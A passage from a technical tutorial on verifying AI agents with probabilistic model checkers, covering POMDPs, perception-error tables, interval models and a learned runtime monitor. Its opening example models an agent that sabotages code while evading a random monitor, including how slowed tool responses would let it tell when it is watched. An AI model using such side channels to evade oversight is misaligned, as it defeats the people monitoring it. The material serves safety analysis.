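Another objection is that the worst-case policy may be impossible in practice, because a policy in an MDP can depend on every variable in the model, including ones the real decision-maker cannot see. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) compares this to a game of Mastermind in which the player already knows the secret code.

Suppose an agent wants to sabotage the code it is working on, and a monitor watches 90% of its steps, chosen at random. The agent can wait or cheat at each step. If the monitor is watching when it cheats, the agent is caught and the run ends. Otherwise the sabotage succeeds. The agent does not know whether the monitor is watching:

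```
pomdp

observables s endobservables

module sabotage
  s  : [0..3] init 0;     // 0 new step, 1 deciding, 2 caught, 3 harm
  on : bool init false;   // hidden flag: is the monitor watching?

  [draw]  s=0  -> 0.9:(s'=1)&(on'=true) + 0.1:(s'=1)&(on'=false);
  [wait]  s=1  -> (s'=0)&(on'=false);
  [cheat] s=1  -> (s'=(on ? 2 : 3));
  [end]   s>=2 -> true;
endmodule
```

With `mdp` as the first keyword and no `observables` line, `Pmax=? [ F s=3 ]` returns 1 because the worst-case policy reads the flag, waits while the monitor is watching, and cheats as soon as the monitor is not watching. A real agent that cannot see the flag succeeds only 10% of the time, and waiting doesn't help it.

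The file above describes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which every state has an observation and a policy can use only past observations and actions. PRISM's guide *Partially Observable Models* explains that variables are hidden unless the modeller declares them observable. Here the agent sees s but not `on`, and the maximum is 10%. States with the same observation must offer the same actions, or the available actions would reveal which state the model is in. The target must also be observable, so the query uses s.

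Hiding a variable in the model assumes that the real agent can't learn anything about it, which may be false. Suppose the monitor watches 90% of steps and slows down the agent's tools, so that responses are slow in 90% of watched steps and 10% of unwatched ones. An agent that waits for a fast response before cheating succeeds half the time. Unless the model includes response speed as an additional observable, it will understate the risk by a factor of five.

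Norman, Parker and Zou (2017) show how much hidden information can matter in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*. One example is a protocol for sending information so that neither side can later deny taking part. The sender secretly picks a number of rounds between 1 and K, and the recipient can cheat by stopping at the right moment. With K = 4, the recipient succeeds with probability 0.25. If the model makes everything visible, this probability is 1, because the recipient can see the secret number.

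This precision requires more computation. A policy that cannot observe the state has to work with a belief, a probability for each state the model might be in. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, and no algorithm can calculate the exact maximum for every POMDP. PRISM calculates values for a finite grid of beliefs, which gives an upper bound on the maximum, and then evaluates a concrete policy, which gives a lower bound. A finer grid usually brings the bounds closer together, but the number of grid points grows quickly. For the protocol with K = 4, a model with 39 states needed 1,685 grid points and 0.2 seconds for an exact answer. With K = 8, the model had only 125 states, but a grid of about a million points took 124 seconds and still left bounds of 0.13 and 0.18.

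It is often possible to avoid a POMDP:

- **Check the MDP first.** Hiding variables only removes policies, so it can never raise the maximum probability of harm. If the MDP meets the safety bound, the POMDP does too.
- **Draw the hidden value later.** The monitor's flag affects nothing until the agent cheats, so the model can draw it at that moment with `[cheat] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);`. An ordinary MDP with this command returns 10%.
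- **Replace the hidden value with its current probability.** Giaquinta and colleagues could not put the objects' positions in the drone's model, because the best policy would fly straight to them, and PRISM's POMDP prototype could not handle the model. They removed the positions and gave each unexplored cell a probability of containing an object, equal to the number of missing objects divided by the number of unexplored cells.

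The MDP is a safe substitute only when the question is about the worst case. When the modeller is looking for the best policy, the MDP gives too optimistic a result because it lets the policy use information that would be hidden in practice. In a model of a wireless network by Norman and colleagues, the best scheduler that cannot see the state of the channels drops 19.3 packets on average. The MDP gives 15.9, which such a scheduler cannot achieve.

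The order in which modules run can also depend on hidden values. The earlier minimum of 3.0% for two refund agents side by side required a scheduler whose choices depended on which agent had an unnoticed error. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (2007) proposes a way to rule out such schedulers for security protocols. *Late Weak Bisimulation for Markov Automata* (2012) discusses distributed schedulers, under which each component decides using only what the others have already communicated to it.

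### Starting with the least constrained environment

*Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) repeats earlier advice to begin with the simplest environment, in which the agent may perceive any combination of inputs at any time. Its example is a cruise control that perceives whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, and whether the driver is braking or accelerating. A non-probabilistic model checker confirmed that the car always eventually either believes it is safe or brakes. The check covered 4,906 states and took about 32 minutes.

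Ferrando and colleagues then assumed that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the check to 1,677 states and about 8 minutes. They also tested a version of the cruise control that always obeys the driver. It passed with these assumptions but failed without them, and in a simulator they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. If they had started with the assumptions, they would have had no sign that safety depended on the driver's behaviour. When a proof relies on such an assumption, a monitor can check the assumption while the system runs.

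For a probabilistic model, this suggests treating all decisions by users, attackers and the agent as nondeterministic at first. If the specification holds, the result needs no assumptions about how they will decide. If the specification fails, the modeller can examine the worst-case policy and add a constraint if something in the real system rules that policy out. The modeller should record each constraint and the reason for it.

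Events with a well-measured frequency should have probabilities from the start. If the refund agent's model also used a nondeterministic choice for whether the reviewer misses each error, the range would be 0 to 33%, and the measurements of the reviewer would not affect the result.

A nondeterministic choice also covers only the options the modeller has listed. The maximum of 9.1% holds for every sequence of routine and novel tasks, but an attacker may find a third kind of task that causes an error 20% of the time. A session made up of such tasks would lead to harm with probability 29%.

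## Separating the true state from what the agent perceives

The saboteur in the POMDP example could not see whether the monitor was watching. Ordinary agents also have incomplete information about their surroundings, so they act on estimates that can be wrong. If a model uses one variable for both the true state and the agent's estimate of it, the agent always knows the true state, and the model cannot include accidents that begin with a misperception.

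Suppose the refund agent's payment tool times out in 2% of calls after it has already paid the customer. The agent assumes that the payment failed and tries again:

```
dtmc

module refund
  paid : [0..2] init 0;     // world: payments the customer has received
  seen : bool init false;   // estimate: does the agent think it has paid?

  [] !seen -> 0.98:(paid'=min(2,paid+1))&(seen'=true)
            + 0.02:(paid'=min(2,paid+1));
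  [] seen  -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = paid=2;
```

The customer receives a second payment with probability 2%. If the guards were `paid=0` and `paid>0` instead, the agent would stop after the first payment and this probability would be 0.

The label uses the world variable because harm depends on the true state, while the guards use only the estimate. PRISM doesn't enforce this separation, but a modeller can check it by searching the agent's commands for the names of world variables.

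### Replacing a neural network with a table of its errors

In this example a single number describes the misperception. For an agent that sees through a camera, the estimate comes from a neural network, and neither the network nor the set of possible images would fit into a PRISM model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, the aircraft study mentioned earlier, replaces both with a table of measured errors. The network is TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading, and a controller then chooses whether to turn.

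The PRISM model has these variables:

| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `cte` | True position | 0 centre, 1 left, 3 far left, 2 right, 4 far right, −1 off the taxiway |
| `he` | True heading | 0 straight, 1 left, 2 right, −1 turned too far |
| `cte_est`, `he_est` | TaxiNet's estimates | As above, without −1 |
| `a` | Controller's action | 0 straight on, 1 turn left, 2 turn right |
| `pc` | Program counter | 0 to 5 |
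| `k` | Step count | 1 to N |

Each position is a band 3.2 metres wide, and each heading covers about 23 degrees. The aircraft is off the taxiway if it is more than 8 metres from the line, and it has turned too far if its heading is more than 35 degrees off.

Boeing supplied 11,108 test images with known positions and headings. The researchers ran TaxiNet on all of them and counted the results in a confusion matrix, a table of true values against estimates. This is the one for heading:

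| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for one PRISM command. An aircraft heading right appears in 1,972 images, and TaxiNet read 744 of them, or 37.7%, as straight. The command for the last row is

```
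[] he=2 & v=1 & pc=2 -> 0.377:(he_est'=0)&(pc'=3)
                      + 0.107:(he_est'=1)&(pc'=3)
                      + 0.516:(he_est'=2)&(pc'=3);
```

The variable `v` records whether the image has passed a check described below. A second matrix does the same for position. The program counter then moves to the controller, which reads only the two estimates, and then to the aircraft's movement, which depends on the true state and the action. Because the controller is fixed and uses only the latest estimates, the model is an ordinary Markov chain, and no POMDP is needed.

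The table's size depends only on how many positions and headings the model distinguishes, so a network with billions of parameters would need no more commands than a small one. The modeller doesn't need access to the network's internals, and developers usually compute confusion matrices anyway. The refund agent's miss probability m is in effect one entry of such a table, with "error" and "no error" as the true values.

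The TaxiNet study is a convenient example because its code is public, but the idea is slightly older. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives an algorithm for building a Markov chain from a confusion matrix. The TaxiNet researchers also credit their own earlier work on designing controllers.

### One step by hand

Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but heading right, so it should turn left. According to the published code, the controller turns right instead in two cases. One is that TaxiNet reads the position as centre and the heading as left. The other is that it reads the position as left and the heading as straight or left. On the centre line, TaxiNet reads the position as centre with probability 0.842, as left with 0.01 and as right with 0.148. The probability of the wrong turn is therefore

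```
0.842 × 0.107 + 0.01 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.095
```

In the model, an aircraft heading right that turns further right has always turned too far, so this 9.5% is the probability of a heading error in one step. The controller corrects the heading with probability 57%. It goes straight on with probability 34%, and the aircraft then drifts to the right of the line.

For an aircraft on the line and heading left, the corresponding probability is only 0.148 × 0.043, or 0.6%. The difference arises because TaxiNet recognises 96% of left headings but only 52% of right ones. The researchers suspect that the camera's position causes this imbalance.

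If the controller read `cte` and `he` instead of the estimates, the probability of any error would be 0. The aircraft starts on the line and heading straight, so the controller would never turn it.

### The run-time guard and the confidence intervals

The study also models a guard that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to misread. The researchers derived its rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. Each rule describes a pattern of values inside the network. For every image in that set that matched a rule, TaxiNet had misjudged the position by more than a metre or the heading by more than 5 degrees.

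Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 76% of these, compared with 70% without the guard. In the example above, the probability of the wrong turn falls from 9.5% to 4.7%.

The probabilities in both models are estimates from a limited number of images. To measure the resulting uncertainty, the researchers used FACT, a model checker that computes confidence intervals. FACT takes the counts from the confusion matrices, derives a formula for the probability of an error in terms of the unknown transition probabilities, and searches for the formula's smallest and largest plausible values.

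This worked only for very short runs. PRISM checked the guarded model with N = 30 in less than 0.1 seconds, whereas FACT could not go beyond N = 4 in two hours. The code lets the aircraft move only while `k<N`, so N = 4 allows three moves, the minimum needed to leave the taxiway from the centre line. Without the guard, the published probabilities give a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway in those three moves and a 1.7% chance of a heading error. The intervals therefore show how the limited data affect the first few seconds of taxiing, but not a longer run.

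Even for these runs, the researchers had to remove from the model every misreading that did not occur in the data, such as reading a left heading as right, which TaxiNet did in none of 2,101 images. In one comparison, this cut FACT's running time from 141 seconds to 6 and barely changed the interval. But the simplified model treats such misreadings as impossible, although the data show only that they are rare.

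### When bad images come in a row

The study assumes that the test images are representative and that their distribution does not change over time. The model also draws a new, independent reading at every step, even if the aircraft has hardly moved.

The assumption that readings are independent matters most for the guard, which makes the system abort after a set number of rejections in a row. Under this assumption, the probability of three consecutive rejections is about 0.6%, and the probability of ten, the limit in the published code, is about 3 in 100 million. But if glare from a low sun persists in the camera, the first rejection makes the rest nearly certain, and both probabilities are close to 18%.

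Whether failures repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, considers errors in locating an oncoming car. It treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by the car's reflective surface, because the reflection persists from one image to the next.

The published model needs only a small change to represent lasting glare, because `v` already records whether the last image passed. The guard's single command becomes two:

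```
const double r = 0.9;                  // a rejection follows a rejection
const double e = 0.179*(1-r)/0.821;    // a rejection follows a pass

[] pc=0 & i<M & v=1 -> 1-e:(v'=1)&(pc'=1)&(i'=0) + e:(v'=0)&(i'=i+1);
[] pc=0 & i<M & v=0 -> 1-r:(v'=1)&(pc'=1)&(i'=0) + r:(v'=0)&(i'=i+1);
```

Here `i` counts the rejections in a row and `M` is the number allowed. The formula for `e` keeps the long-run share of rejected images at 17.9%, so a test that only counts rejections could not distinguish this model from the original. The probability that a series of readings starting at a random moment are all rejected is 0.179 for the first, multiplied by r for each further one:

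| Probability that a rejection follows a rejection (r) | Three in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.179 (independent) | 0.6% | 0.000003% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| 1 (glare never ends) | 17.9% | 17.9% |

The researchers conclude that the system is very unlikely to abort and that the fail-safe mechanism therefore works well. With independent readings, the system would abort in about one in a million runs of 30 rounds. With r = 0.9, it would abort in 22% of such runs, unless another error ended the run first. The conclusion depends on r, which the study did not measure. Measuring r requires images in the order the camera took them, with the real interval between readings.

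Lasting misreadings also affect the main safety result. An aircraft that is right of the line and heading right leaves the taxiway if the controller steers straight twice. The published tables give this a probability of 0.199 × 0.172, or 3.4%. If the same glare causes both misreadings, the probability could be as high as 17%.

The length of perception failures can matter as much as their frequency. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as each gap in detection was short enough.

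### Light, position and heading

A change of lighting can last for a whole run, and TaxiNet is sensitive to it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet read 91% of the headings correctly in bright images and 54% in dark ones. The researchers, three of whom had worked on the original study, built a separate table for each condition and calculated the probability of an error within 40 steps:

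| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn again at every step | 30.7% |

These are worst cases for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and heading straight. The last row is for the original method, which pools all the images.

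The pooled figure is a reasonable average over bright and dark runs, but it is ten times too high for a bright run and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. The accuracy figures imply that about 43% of the images are bright, and if the same share of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average risk would be roughly 33%. If a safety requirement has to hold at night, the model needs a variable for the light that selects the right table. The modeller can leave its initial value as a nondeterministic choice, so that the checker reports the risk in the worse condition.

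For runs in which the light can change, Watson and colleagues give a bound that holds for any order of bright and dark 20-step blocks. From a suitable starting position, the probability of an error within k blocks is at most 1 − 0.694^k. The bound is valid but soon becomes useless, reaching 52% after two blocks and 97% after ten. Within each block, their model still draws each image independently of the others.

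The original study also simplifies by assuming that TaxiNet's errors in position and heading are independent. If they are not, the two tables do not determine how often the controller turns the wrong way. When the aircraft is on the line and heading right, as in the example, a wrong turn usually requires TaxiNet to read the heading as left and the position as centre. The probability of a wrong turn could range from 0, if TaxiNet misread the position as right every time it misread the heading this way, to 11.7%, if it always read the position correctly when it did so. The study's 9.5% is near the top of this range, but its figures for other states may not be near the top of theirs.

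The original researchers mention that a single table for position and heading together would be more precise, and Watson and colleagues use one. The separate heading table averages over all the positions in the test images, so if TaxiNet estimates headings less accurately far from the line, the table is wrong for an aircraft that spends a lot of time there. A joint table avoids this problem because it has one row for each true state, so its probabilities don't depend on how often the aircraft visits that state. However, the same images have to fill 15 rows instead of 5 for position and 3 for heading, which leaves few images for rare states.

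The guard's pass rate is also an average: the model uses 82.1% for every heading. The published counts show that 95% of images with a left heading pass, but only 81% of those with a right heading and 79% of those with a straight one. The model could use a separate rate for each heading without any new data.

### Perception models with a safety margin

Some recent work replaces each entry of the table with a range. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* to address two weaknesses of single numbers. The data are limited, and each row covers a band of real states, so the network may perform better at one end of the band than at the other. They note that earlier methods, including the TaxiNet study, ignore the second weakness.

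Their example is a car that has to brake for an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bands and compute a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each band. Then they fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within that band. This gives an interval MDP, in which transition probabilities are ranges. PRISM computes the best and worst cases over these ranges.

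The test of the method used several models built from 181,000 images collected in a driving simulator. In 500 separate runs that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. The range of results from the widened model included the true probability of a crash at every band width tried. The model with intervals that had not been widened included it only for narrow bands, and the model with single estimated probabilities never did.

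The guarantee requires the fitted curve to allow for at least as much variation within each band as really exists. This largely held in the researchers' tests, but they did not prove it. The proof also assumes that the probability of detection depends only on the car's current state. The method therefore addresses limited data and wide bands, but not lasting glare.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use ranges while the system is running. Their program, called a shield, blocks actions that are too likely to be unsafe. It cannot see the true state, so it keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates the range after every observation. In one of their examples there are two states, and the shield starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for the first. The next observation has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in the first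 state and between 0.2 and 0.4 in the second. The lowest possible new probability for the first state is

```
0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54
```

and the highest is 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it blocks the action, because 0.54 is too low.

The error rates need not be fixed for the shield's guarantee to hold. They can change at every step, as long as they stay within their ranges. This would not cover the change from day to night. The TaxiNet data would give a range of roughly 9% to 12% for reading a right heading as left, and a change of lighting can move such a rate much further. The guaranteed version of the shield is also too slow for the largest models tested. A faster version based on sampling can handle them, but without the same guarantee.

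The network can instead return a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) builds an MDP in which each state consists of the true state and the set that the agent perceives. The controller can then be careful when the set is large. Including these sets makes the model much larger, because TaxiNet's 15 combinations of position and heading have more than 32,000 possible subsets, although most would probably never occur. Scarbro and Mangal also point out that the usual guarantee for such sets can fail if the agent visits different states in operation than it did during data collection.

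*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds an interval MDP from pairs of true and estimated states, and tests whether its probability ranges still fit a new environment. But these ranges, however wide, do not record whether the previous image was bad. A modeller who expects bad images to occur in a row has to add a variable for the cause, or at least for the previous result, and needs recorded sequences to set its probabilities.

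## Estimating transition probabilities from data

The examples so far assumed that the refund agent's probabilities were known. In practice, a modeller usually has to estimate them from traces or from a test of one component, such as showing a reviewer some known errors. These estimates are never exact, and a probability in a PRISM file doesn't show how many observations it is based on.

### From counts to a range

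The simplest estimate of a transition probability is its observed frequency. If the traces contain n(s) visits to state s, and n(s,s') of those visits led directly to s', then the estimate is

```
p(s,s') = n(s,s') / n(s)
```

In an MDP, the modeller counts transitions separately for each action. If the refund agent's reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors, the estimated miss probability m is 0.2, and the formula m/(2 + m) gives a 9.1% probability of harm.

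Another 100 errors would probably give a different count. The Clopper–Pearson interval shows which miss rates are compatible with the data. Its lower end is the rate at which 20 or more misses would occur with a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer would. Both ends are quantiles of beta distributions, so they take two lines of Python:

```
from scipy.stats import beta
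low, high = beta.ppf(0.025, 20, 81), beta.ppf(0.975, 21, 80)
```

With x misses in n checks, the arguments are x and n − x + 1 for the lower end, and x + 1 and n − x for the upper end. Here the range is 0.127 to 0.292. If the model's other numbers are correct, the probability of harm is between 6.0% and 12.7%. With the frequency estimate, the model would appear to meet a limit of 10%, but the data do not rule out a violation. Four times as much data would roughly halve the width of the range. For example, 80 misses in 400 checks would give a probability of harm between 7.5% and 10.8%.

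The "95%" means that if many modellers ran such a test, at least 95% of their ranges would contain the true miss rate, provided the checks are independent and the test errors are like the agent's own.

### Events that never happened in the data

Suppose the reviewer misses none of the 100 errors. The frequency estimate of m is then 0, so the model has no path to harm and `P<0.01 [ F "harm" ]` is true. But a reviewer who misses 1% of errors on average would still have a 37% chance of catching all 100.

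Additive smoothing avoids the zero by adding a small constant α to every count:

```
p(s,s') = ( n(s,s') + α ) / ( n(s) + k α )
```

Here k is the number of possible next states. With α = 1, this is Laplace smoothing. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) traces the method to Laplace's treatise on probability and notes that it gives the right prediction for someone who considered all distributions equally plausible before seeing any data. A related method uses α = 1/2.

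A smoothed estimate is still a single value, and for a safety claim the modeller needs an upper bound on the miss rate. This bound is the miss rate m at which 100 checks without a miss would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives m = 0.0295.

| Method | Miss probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing with α = 1/2 | 0.0050 | 0.2% |
| Smoothing with α = 1 | 0.0098 | 0.5% |
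| One-sided 95% upper bound | 0.0295 | 1.5% |

The first three rows satisfy the 1% limit, but the last row means that 100 checks are too few to show that the limit is met. The reviewer would need 147 checks without a miss, or 233 with one miss.

Smoothing can also distort the results if the modeller applies it to impossible transitions. Suppose a short log contains 20 steps of work, of which 17 led to more work, one to an error and two to completion. Adding 1 to each of these counts raises the probability of harm from 9.1% to 11.8% (with m = 0.2). If the modeller also adds 1 for a direct jump from working to harm, which cannot happen, the probability rises to 31.8%. If smoothing adds a transition from "done" back to work, every run continues until it causes harm.

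### Interval models

So far only the miss rate was uncertain. If all the probabilities come from data, the modeller can give each transition probability a range, as in the interval MDPs for perception errors. This also works for Markov chains.

Suppose the traces contain 220 runs of the refund agent. They include 2,000 steps of work, of which 1,700 led to more work, 100 to an error and 200 to completion. The reviewer missed 20 of the 100 errors. The model has five unknown transition probabilities, three from the working state and two from the error state.

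If each of the five ranges has at most a 1% probability of missing its true value, the probability that at least one misses is at most 5%, even if the misses are related. Five 99% ranges therefore give 95% confidence in the whole model. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes this equal division of the permitted error among the transitions as the standard approach, which uses the range from 0 to 1 wherever there are no data.

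In PRISM, the ranges replace the probabilities:

```
dtmc

module refund
  s : [0..3] init 0;    // 0 working, 1 unnoticed error, 2 done, 3 harm

  [] s=0  -> [0.828,0.870]:(s'=0) + [0.038,0.064]:(s'=1)
           + [0.083,0.118]:(s'=2);
  [] s=1  -> [0.679,0.892]:(s'=0) + [0.108,0.321]:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "harm" = s=3;
```

`Pmin=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 3.4% and `Pmax=? [ F "harm" ]` returns 19.8%. Storm supports interval MDPs too, as Volk and colleagues show in their tutorial.

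To find the maximum, the checker chooses probabilities in each state that lie within their ranges and add up to one. It starts with the lower end of every range and gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous successors first. In the working state, the lower ends are 0.828 for continued work, 0.038 for an error and 0.083 for completion, which leaves 0.051. An error is the most dangerous successor, so its probability rises to the upper end of its range, 0.064. The remaining 0.025 goes to continued work, the next most dangerous, and completion stays at 0.083. The checker repeats this in every round of value iteration because the order of the successors can change when their values change.

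In an interval MDP, the checker must also choose the actions. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) describes this as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent called nature then picks the probabilities. The query `Pminmax=? [ F "harm" ]` returns the lowest probability of harm that a policy can guarantee whatever nature does. Nature usually chooses separately for each state and action. If the same reviewer appears in two states, nature can pick a different miss rate in each, so the bounds can be too wide, as with parameter lifting.

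The interval model gives a wide range for the refund agent because it requires 99% confidence for each transition and then assumes that all of them take their worst values at once. Counting the runs that ended in harm, 20 out of 220, gives a narrower 95% range of 5.6% to 13.7%. Counting runs is better if the only question is how often this agent causes harm under the recorded conditions.

The interval model is more useful than a count of past runs when part of the system changes. If the company hires a new reviewer, the ranges for the agent's work may still apply, and only the reviewer needs a new test. The interval model can also include open choices, which a count cannot.

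Splitting the confidence among many transitions loosens each bound only moderately. With no misses in 100 checks, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.0295 if that rate is the model's only unknown, and 0.094, about three times as high, if it is one of 1,000 unknowns.

### When a range includes zero

In the refund model, it isn't a problem if the interval for the miss rate starts at zero. A miss rate between 0 and 0.0295 gives a probability of harm between 0 and 1.5%. But if an agent never finishes, such as one that processes refunds around the clock, any miss rate above zero means it will eventually cause harm with probability 1, and only a rate of exactly zero means it never will. The range for the probability of harm is therefore 0 to 1, even after a million checks without a miss.

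Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, nature's choice of probabilities within the intervals can change how likely a transition is but cannot remove it. Verification can then use much the same methods as for an ordinary MDP, even for complicated specifications about infinite runs. In an unstable model, nature's choice can also change which states are connected, and the general problem becomes a harder kind of game.

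For plain reachability, value iteration can directly handle probability ranges that include zero, according to Schnitzer and colleagues. For other specifications, modellers who know that a transition is possible commonly replace its lower bound of zero with a tiny positive number. For the agent that never finishes, this gives a probability of harm of 1, however tiny the number.

That answer is correct but not very informative, because it is the same for a careful reviewer and a careless one. The probability of harm over a limited period is more useful. If the agent makes ten errors a day and the miss rate is at most 0.0295, the probability of harm on a given day is at most 26%. Unlike the answer for an unlimited run, this bound gets tighter with more data.

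### Small errors with large effects

Even when no range includes zero, a small error in a transition probability can have a large effect. Suppose each step of an agent's run leads to harm with probability 0.00001 and to completion with probability 0.0001, and otherwise the agent carries on. The probability that the run ends in harm is

```
0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0001) = 1/11 = 9.1%
```

Overestimating the probability of harm by 0.00001 gives a result of 2/12, or 16.7%, while underestimating it by the same amount gives 0. The agent takes about 9,000 steps per run on average, so an error that is negligible in one step can have a large effect over a whole run.

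A long log does not necessarily help. In 100,000 steps, the modeller should expect ten completions and one case of harm, but there is a 37% chance of seeing no harm. Smoothed estimates can also be far off. If 10,000 steps contain one completion and no harm, Laplace smoothing changes these counts to 2 and 1, and the estimated probability of harm becomes 33%.

The precision of this result depends on the number of runs that ended, not on the number of steps. A million steps would contain about 110 endings. If ten of them were harmful, the 95% range for the probability of harm would be 4.4% to 16.1%, which is fairly wide for so much data. A modeller should therefore check how often the rare, decisive transitions occur before trusting a large log.

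### ProbGuard: a monitor learned from 30 traces

The 2026 version of *ProbGuard* describes in detail how the monitor estimates its Markov chain from traces, and also tests how useful the chain's predictions are.

With n predicates (the yes-or-no variables taken from the specification), there are up to 2ⁿ states, and the developers remove contradictory ones. They also list the valid transitions between states. For example, a car that has crashed cannot then reach its destination, so that transition is left out. The system then applies the smoothing formula above to the valid transitions only, with α = 1 and k equal to the number of valid transitions from the current state. All other transitions keep a probability of zero.

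While the agent is running, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. The monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. PRISM can calculate the probabilities for all states in advance, so the monitor adds less than 50 milliseconds per decision in a model with 32 states.

**How much data a guarantee needs.** *ProbGuard* considers two guarantees, both of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) type. This means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned chain's answer is within ε of the true one. The weaker guarantee covers a single reachability probability and allows plain frequency estimates. The stronger one covers a whole class of specifications at once and requires smoothing. It also requires the number of visits to every state to be at least

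```
(1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ') · [ 1/4 − ( max |1/2 − p| − 2ε/3 )² ]
```

where δ' is δ divided by the number of states, and the maximum is over the estimated probabilities p of the transitions from that state. B is the conditioning number, which measures how much the chain can amplify an error in one transition.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the paper gives these requirements:

| Domain | Guarantee | B | Traces required |
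|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Weaker | Not needed | 185 to 1,016 |
| Household tasks | Stronger | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 |

The lowest figure, 185, is the formula's result for a single probability without the factor for B. The highest figure may be too low, because with B = 481 the formula as printed requires at least 12 million visits to every state, and 100,000 short household tasks could hardly provide that many.

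For driving, the stronger guarantee requires too much data to be practical. The system records a state every tenth of a second, so the car nearly always stays in the same state, and some transitions have probabilities below 0.00001. B is between 10 million and 100 million, which multiplies the required number of visits by more than 10¹⁴. Recording a state only when it changes would probably reduce the problem, but the model would then need another way to represent time.

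The experiments used 30 traces per scenario, far fewer than either guarantee requires. The researchers say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify the model. The individual probabilities are still uncertain. In one driving scenario, the model gives a slow car a 47% risk of collision with no priority vehicle ahead and a 57% risk with one. The paper presents this difference as a sign that the model is well calibrated, but it could easily be due to chance, because a proportion near one half estimated from 30 runs has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points. Even with enough traces, ε = 0.1 would mean that the true risk could be 15% when the model predicts 5%.

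In the household-task experiments, the agent was GPT-4o-mini, working in a simulated home. The monitor either stopped the agent or re-prompted it by adding a warning to its prompt and letting it continue. The warning included the rule at risk, the agent's current state and the transition that caused concern.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
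| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also cut completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. These are relative drops of 94% and 82%, so the monitor was only moderately good at distinguishing unsafe runs from those that would have completed the task, and much of the safety gain came from stopping nearly every run.

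Re-prompting reduced unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, which was better than stopping at θ = 0.5 on both measures. However, the chain was learned from an agent that received no warnings. Re-prompting warns the agent and changes its behaviour, so the chain's predictions may no longer apply afterwards.

The researchers also tested the monitor on a driving system in a simulator, in seven scenarios that led to violations. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on the safe runs and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The false-alarm rate was 75% at θ = 0.5, and at θ = 0.7 the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, comes from θ = 0.7, but a monitor that always raises an alarm would warn even earlier. In the same scenario, the monitor warned 12.57 seconds ahead at θ = 0.3, which is a fairer measure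 of what it can do.

### Sharing data between transitions

Modellers can often use what they know about the system to reduce the data they need. The simplest way is to pool the counts of transitions that have the same probability. Suppose the refund agent handles five kinds of request, and the reviewer has checked 20 errors of each kind and missed four of each. If the modeller estimates a separate miss rate for each kind, each rate needs a 99% range to give 95% confidence overall. Each range is 0.036 to 0.507, and the probability of harm is between 1.8% and 20.2%. If the miss rate is the same for all five kinds, the modeller can pool the data into 20 misses in 100 checks, and the range for the probability of harm shrinks to 6.0% to 12.7%.

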